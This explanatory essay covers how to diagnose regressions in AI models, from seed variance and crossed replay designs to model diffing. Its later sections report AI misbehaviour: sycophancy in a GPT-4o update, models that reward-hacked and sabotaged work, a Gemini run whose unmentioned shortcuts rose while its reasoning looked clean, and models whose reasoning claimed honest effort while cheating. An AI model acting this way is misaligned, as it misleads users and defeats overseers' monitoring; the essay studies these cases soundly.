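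The replay should use a crossed design, with the old and new models each running in both the old and new builds. Tao of Mac's *Notes on GPT 5.x Model Regressions* (2026) describes a user's test that covers half of this design, comparing two models in one setup. The blogger asked GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 to find and fix faults in identical copies of one codebase, using the same instruction, system prompt and tools, and repeated the test five times. The blogger judged the older model's fixes more complete. This is much stronger evidence than a single bad answer, but it covers only one codebase, and the blogger was already annoyed with GPT-5.5. Grading the fixes without knowing which model wrote them would have reduced the risk of bias.

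Dates can help separate overlapping causes. In Claude Code, only the lower effort default was active from March 4 to 25. The deletion bug began on March 26 and lasted about three days after the lower default ended on April 7. None of the three changes was active between April 10 and 16, so a user on an updated build who still got poor results then probably had some other problem. Settings can also help separate causes. A user who had manually chosen high effort should have seen no decline before March 26.

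Reverting changes one at a time can miss a fault when either of two changes is enough to cause the failure:

| Changes still active | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Both | 60% |
| Only the first | 60% |
| Only the second | 60% |
| Neither | 80% |

When either of two changes is enough to cause the 20-point loss, reverting only one appears to do nothing, and the loss shows up only when both are reverted. Two changes can also be harmless separately but damaging together. Anthropic says the brevity instruction hurt coding in combination with other changes to the prompt. A revert can also cause a fault, as removing the December workaround did.

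A fall in complaints isn't enough to confirm the fix, because a run of bad luck would also have ended by itself. The strongest check is to put the fault back in a test copy and see whether the result falls again, but this isn't always possible. In 2025, Anthropic was unable to reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 and reverted the change there only as a precaution, so the bug's effect on that model is suspected but not confirmed.

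The investigator should also check that the fix reached users. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) mentions a user who found the brevity instructions still in the system prompt after the announced revert. The user's workaround improved the output, and InfoQ takes the improvement as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. But the workaround countered five suspected problems at once, so the improvement can't show that the brevity instructions were the cause.

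### How much weight user reports deserve

In both of Anthropic's cases, users noticed a decline before the company's tests detected it. Anthropic says the specific, reproducible examples people sent made the 2026 fixes possible. Users try far more kinds of work than any test suite contains, and they work on the computers and in the long sessions where faults occur. Expert judgement can also be useful before a release. OpenAI released an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 despite the concerns of some expert testers, according to FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025).

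But complaints can also increase when the service is no worse. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) raises the possibility that people had got used to Claude and begun to notice its flaws, which would fit the rising share of "both are bad" votes on Chatbot Arena. Complaints can also increase because there are more users. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites an estimate that growth in users of the Claude app more than doubled in March. And people are more likely to post about a bad session than an ordinary one. If one session in a thousand goes very badly by chance, a million sessions produce a thousand people with a convincing story.

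Including numbers doesn't necessarily make a report of decline more reliable. In April 2026 the operators of BridgeBench, a test of false statements, announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% and called the model "nerfed". VentureBeat (2026) reports that a critic found the earlier run had six tasks and the later one 30. By the critic's figures, the score on the six shared tasks had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%, and most of that drop came from a single result that nobody had repeated.

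A more careful report shows how users can be right about a change and wrong about its cause. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) used Claude to analyse logs from 6,852 Claude Code sessions, with 234,760 tool calls. Between early February and late March, the number of files the agent read per edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0, and the user interrupted it about six times as often. benvanik attributed the decline to reduced reasoning and linked it to the weeks in early March when Claude Code stopped showing users the reasoning text.

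Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that hiding the reasoning changed only the display. He also pointed out that the stored logs would no longer contain it, which could mislead anyone analyzing them. That objection doesn't apply to the counts of files read, but those counts weaken the analysis's explanation, because the number of files read per edit had already fallen from 6.3 to 2.5 by the week the hiding began.

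Cherny named two other changes: a mode introduced with Opus 4.6 on February 9 that lets the model decide how long to reason, and the lower effort default in March. The February change fits the timing better, but the new model arrived in the same month. The user also went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to running between five and ten or more in early March, across ten projects. The logs are good evidence that the agent behaved differently, but they don't show which of these changes caused it. The three changes that Anthropic later identified don't explain the February decline, because the earliest began on March 4.

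Some parts of a company's denial are stronger evidence than others. The Decoder reported that in 2024, after an earlier wave of complaints, Anthropic said it had found no widespread problem and had not changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the way it served the model. The statement about changes is the stronger evidence, because the company can check its own records, whereas its tests later missed several real faults. Nolan writes that in 2026 the company at first implied that users were largely to blame, though Anthropic denies that it wasn't open with them.

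Many incidents end without a public explanation. In May 2026 OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.5 was performing worse for some users, and closed the incident about a day and a half later. The timeline, preserved in Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026), mentions a "mitigation" but no cause. Another notice, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), opened on October 27 with only the statement that the company was investigating a potential issue.

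## Linking a difference in the weights to a cause in training

Suppose an evaluator runs the old and new versions of a model on the same hardware, with the same scaffold, prompts and settings, and a gap between their results remains after many repeats. The gap then comes from the weights, but any training decision that changed between the two versions could have caused it.

Models from different companies differ in training data, size, architecture, fine-tuning and random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. A single gap in scores isn't enough to work out how much each of these five causes contributed. Versions of one model have more in common, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update often combines many small adjustments to training, and that GPT-4o received five major updates to its personality and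 helpfulness in about a year. OpenAI admitted that its release notes for one of these updates gave too little information about the changes.

### Underspecified training

A training pipeline can be underspecified in a different sense from a request. According to *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), a pipeline is underspecified if it could produce many different models with about the same accuracy on held-out test examples from the same source as the training data. These models may behave differently on other data, and nothing in the pipeline favours the ones that behave well.

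To show this, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, changing only the seed:

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across copies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

Pixelation lowered some copies' scores much more than others', and scores on standard images barely predicted which copies would lose the most. If pixelation had only made the task harder, all the copies would have lost about the same amount.

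D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in BERT, an early language model. They trained five copies from scratch and fine-tuned each one 20 times. On a task that required working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy was always between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the copies differed considerably in how much they relied on stereotypes about which jobs men and women do. An evaluator who found such a difference between two releases might look for its cause in the training data, even though a different random seed would have been enough to produce it.

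### How much the seed matters in newer models

*PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) added 45 training runs to an existing family of small language models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training was mostly similar across seeds, apart from a few outlier runs.

Similar overall results can hide differences in particular answers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, took five of the ten seeds at each size and compared the probabilities that the models gave to the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

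KL(P, Q) = Σ P log(P/Q)

P and Q are two models' probabilities for the same next token, and the result is zero if they agree exactly. The larger models grew more alike late in training, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they started. Models disagreed more on rare words than on common ones, and more on nouns and verbs than on words like "the". The seed may therefore affect answers about obscure names more than it affects an average score.

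Results for somewhat larger models depend on what the researchers vary. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), the standard deviation across three training seeds on one group of tests was 0.41 to 0.56 points for models with 1.34 billion parameters and 0.03 to 0.09 points for models with 3.33 billion. But varying the random sample of training documents gave a standard deviation of 0.45 points in one of the larger setups. The exact figures are uncertain because three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

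Fine-tuning can be less stable. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a variance of 18.2 across five seeds on one language task, a standard deviation of 4.3 points.

Whether any of this matters depends on the claim. Someone choosing between two released versions can ignore seed variation, because the weights they will use are already fixed. Someone who claims that new training data improved the model has to include it, because the same data with another seed would have given a different model. If σ is the standard deviation across seeds and a developer trains each recipe R times, the seeds contribute this much to the standard error of the gap:

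√(2σ² / R)

If each recipe's score has a standard deviation of σ = 0.5 points across seeds, the difference between two recipes with one run each has a standard error of 0.7 points, so a gap of 1 point could easily come from the seeds. Three runs of each recipe reduce the standard error to 0.4 points. Testing the models on more questions doesn't reduce it.

### Five kinds of evidence

The table lists the main methods, from the strongest evidence about causes to the weakest:

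| Method | What it needs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining with one change | The full recipe and enough computing power for several runs | The change causes the difference, in that recipe |
| Comparing checkpoints | Weights saved during training | When the difference appeared |
| Reverting one component | The developer's access to the recipe | The difference depends on that component |
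| Model diffing | The weights of both models | Which internal features differ |
| Correlating outputs | Outputs from many released models | Which causes are worth testing |

Reverting a component can be as convincing as retraining with one change if the developer reruns the whole recipe with several seeds. It ranks lower here because developers usually revert components in response to a problem, while also changing other things.

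### Retraining with one change

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested the effect of training a model on artificial data before its ordinary training. At 3 billion parameters, the researchers trained models with and without this extra stage, using three seeds for each. For each category of practical task, the effect had the same direction with all three seeds. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, while models without the extra stage differed among themselves by 1.6 points. With only one seed, the researchers could have reported either a small loss or a small gain in grammar.

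Smaller experiments can use more seeds and a proper control. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) fine-tuned copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on text meant to strengthen its preference for one sentence pattern over another. Across five seeds, the preference score rose by an average of 0.73, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Control copies, which were also fine-tuned, shifted by only 0.03, which rules out the possibility that any fine-tuning would have had the same effect.

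A crossed design can separate two stages of training. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each on two sets of instructions, Tulu-2 and Flan. With three seeds per combination, this made twelve models. Each model then received a score for each of 32 biases, and the researchers calculated how far apart the models' lists of scores were:

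| Models grouped by | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| Instruction data | 1.24 | 1.28 |

Models that shared a pretrained model were more alike than models that shared instruction data, and only the grouping by pretrained model was clearly better than chance. In a more detailed analysis of individual scenarios, both groupings were better than chance, so the instruction data probably had a smaller effect of its own.

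The experiment can't show what in pretraining was responsible, because OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture. To save money, Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA and a reduced version of Flan, and their copies only partly reproduced the biases of the original fine-tuned models, with correlations of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. LoRA may also have limited how far fine-tuning could move the models, which would make pretraining look more important. If pretraining and fine-tuning interact, the share of a gap attributed to each depends on which is changed first, as with models and scaffolds.

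A cause established in one training recipe may also have a different effect in another. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* describes an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training later misbehaved in all of the company's tests, including by sabotaging work. When other researchers repeated the experiment with open models, the models learned to cheat just as consistently, but only some models and runs showed the wider misbehaviour.

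### Comparing checkpoints

Some developers of open models publish checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training. An evaluator can run the same test on each one to find out when a behaviour appeared.

Fehlauer and colleagues used checkpoints to find when models trained with different seeds diverged. For about the first 16 training steps, the models gave every token nearly the same probability, so their outputs were similar. They became more alike until about step 256, as they learned how common each word is. They diverged sharply between steps 256 and 2,000, when they began to use context. The larger models then slowly grew more alike again. The models' predictions improved throughout, so a graph of average performance would not have shown the divergence.

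A date doesn't settle the cause, though. These are two of the bias scores that Itzhak and colleagues measured before and after the original fine-tuning, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Bias | OLMo before | OLMo after | T5 before | T5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overvaluing certain outcomes | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Judging valid arguments by whether the conclusion is believable | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |

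Fine-tuning brought out the biases, but the pretrained model largely determined their direction. When the researchers swapped the two sets of instructions, most OLMo copies still had negative scores and most T5 copies still had positive ones. Someone without the swapped copies would have blamed the instruction data, because most of the change came during fine-tuning.

### Reverting one component

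In 2026 OpenAI investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that a personality setting called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the other settings. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal that was meant to pick out good answers but happened to favour metaphors about creatures. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to other settings.

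According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often once the personality was gone, but that was a change to the product, so the drop isn't evidence about the weights. GPT-5.5, which started training before OpenAI found the cause, is better evidence of a cause in training, because it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did even though it never had the Nerdy setting. However, the two models also differed in many other ways.

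OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the training data at the same time, so fewer mentions of goblins in a later model would not show which step had worked. To separate the two effects, the company would have to train one copy with only the reward removed and another with only the data filtered. OpenAI also told GPT-5.5 in its coding tool, Codex, not to mention goblins unless they were relevant, so anyone comparing versions has to remove that instruction first.

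### Model diffing

Model diffing compares what happens inside two models as they read the same text. One common tool, the crosscoder, is a small network that learns a set of features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. It uses these features to reconstruct both models' activations, the numbers that a model calculates internally as it processes text. Each feature has a direction in model A, d_A, and another in model B, d_B. Their relative length shows whether the feature belongs mainly to one model:

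R = |d_A| / (|d_A| + |d_B|)

R is 0.5 for a feature that both models share equally, and 1 for one that exists only in A.

Ordinary crosscoders tend to learn features that both models share, so Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved some features for each model. They trained this version on 100 million pairs of activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They found a feature for agreeing with the Chinese Communist Party's positions in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Strengthening the Llama feature made the model assert American superiority, and adjusting the Qwen feature increased or decreased censorship on sensitive topics.

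These interventions are good evidence that the features affect what the models write, but they don't show whether the features came from pretraining documents, instruction data or a reward signal. The main advantage of model diffing is that it can find differences nobody thought to test for.

It can also report differences that don't exist. On artificial data with known differences, Jiralerspong and Bricken's version found more of them than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it usually reported more false ones too. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes two ways that training a crosscoder can make a shared concept look unique to the fine-tuned model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that existing crosscoders also miss the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning causes. An update to an existing model may consist largely of such changes.

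### Correlating outputs across released models

Outsiders who can't retrain a model can check whether released models that share a feature of their training also behave alike. Itzhak and colleagues did this with six versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or the ShareGPT dataset. The models' bias scores again clustered mainly by the pretrained model they came from.

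This agrees with their controlled experiment and avoids its reliance on LoRA, but six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match with the pretrained models would have a 10% probability by chance. Models with the same pretrained base also share a size, an architecture and a tokenizer. Any of these could explain the grouping, and adding more versions of the same two bases would not separate them. Measures of distance between outputs, like those used to check endpoints, have the same limitation.

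### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. It began to withdraw the update three days later. The company's initial explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on May 2, OpenAI said it believed that several changes in the update had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. These changes affected how the model used feedback, memory and newer data, and they included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

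A simple calculation shows how changes that seem harmless separately could do this. Suppose training rewards an answer according to

reward = (1 − w) × main signal + w × user ratings

An honest answer gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.4 from users, and a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. Each of three changes raises w by 0.1:

| Changes made | w | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
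| One | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Two | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Three | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Any one change leaves the honest answer ahead, but all three together make flattery the better strategy, and training then reinforces it.

OpenAI's evidence doesn't establish that this is what happened. The company called its account an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". Withdrawing the update restored more balanced answers, which supports blaming the update as a whole. But OpenAI doesn't report a run in which it removed the ratings signal and kept everything else. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

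OpenAI also wrote that each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. This is weak evidence for a combined effect, because the release process had no test for sycophancy, so one change could have caused most of the problem by itself and still passed. To fully separate the effects of three changes, OpenAI would need to train all eight combinations and measure sycophancy in each, preferably with several seeds.

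### When training changes only what a model says

Even when the cause in training is known, the outputs can give a misleading picture of its effect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

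Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, explains that the 61% refers to how often words related to shortcuts appeared. Over the same run, signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. If actual shortcuts rose by the same proportion, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end:

| | Start | End |
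|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

An evaluator who counted words in the model's reasoning would have reported a large improvement, although the model was taking more shortcuts than before. By this estimate, the model mentioned only about 10% fewer shortcuts, so it probably also used fewer of the counted words when it mentioned one.

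Google compared this run with a similar one in which the reasoning was hidden from the grading process. In that second run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, though it comes from a small run that was not part of any released model. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the 26% rise, since models can also discover more shortcuts as training continues.

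Training can have this effect without penalising the reasoning directly. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with open models in which researchers added a penalty for drifting too far from the original model's outputs. The models still learned to take shortcuts, but their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

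### Asking the model why it changed

These results are one reason to distrust a model's explanation of its own behaviour, since training can change the explanation and the behaviour separately. Explaining why it changed from an earlier version is even harder for a model, because its weights contain no log of training and it has no access to its predecessor's answers unless someone puts them in the prompt.

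The model can nevertheless write a plausible answer, because its training data may include release notes, news reports and complaints about other models. If someone asks why it has become more agreeable, it might blame thumbs-up ratings because that was the explanation reported for GPT-4o. The wording of the question can also affect the answer. If a user asks "Why have you become lazier?", a model that tends to agree with users may explain a decline that never happened.

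An evaluator can test a new version's explanation of why its outputs changed by asking the old version the same question, or by asking the new version about a change that nobody made. If the answers are just as detailed and confident, the original explanation should not count as evidence. A developer may still find it useful for choosing which component to try reverting first.
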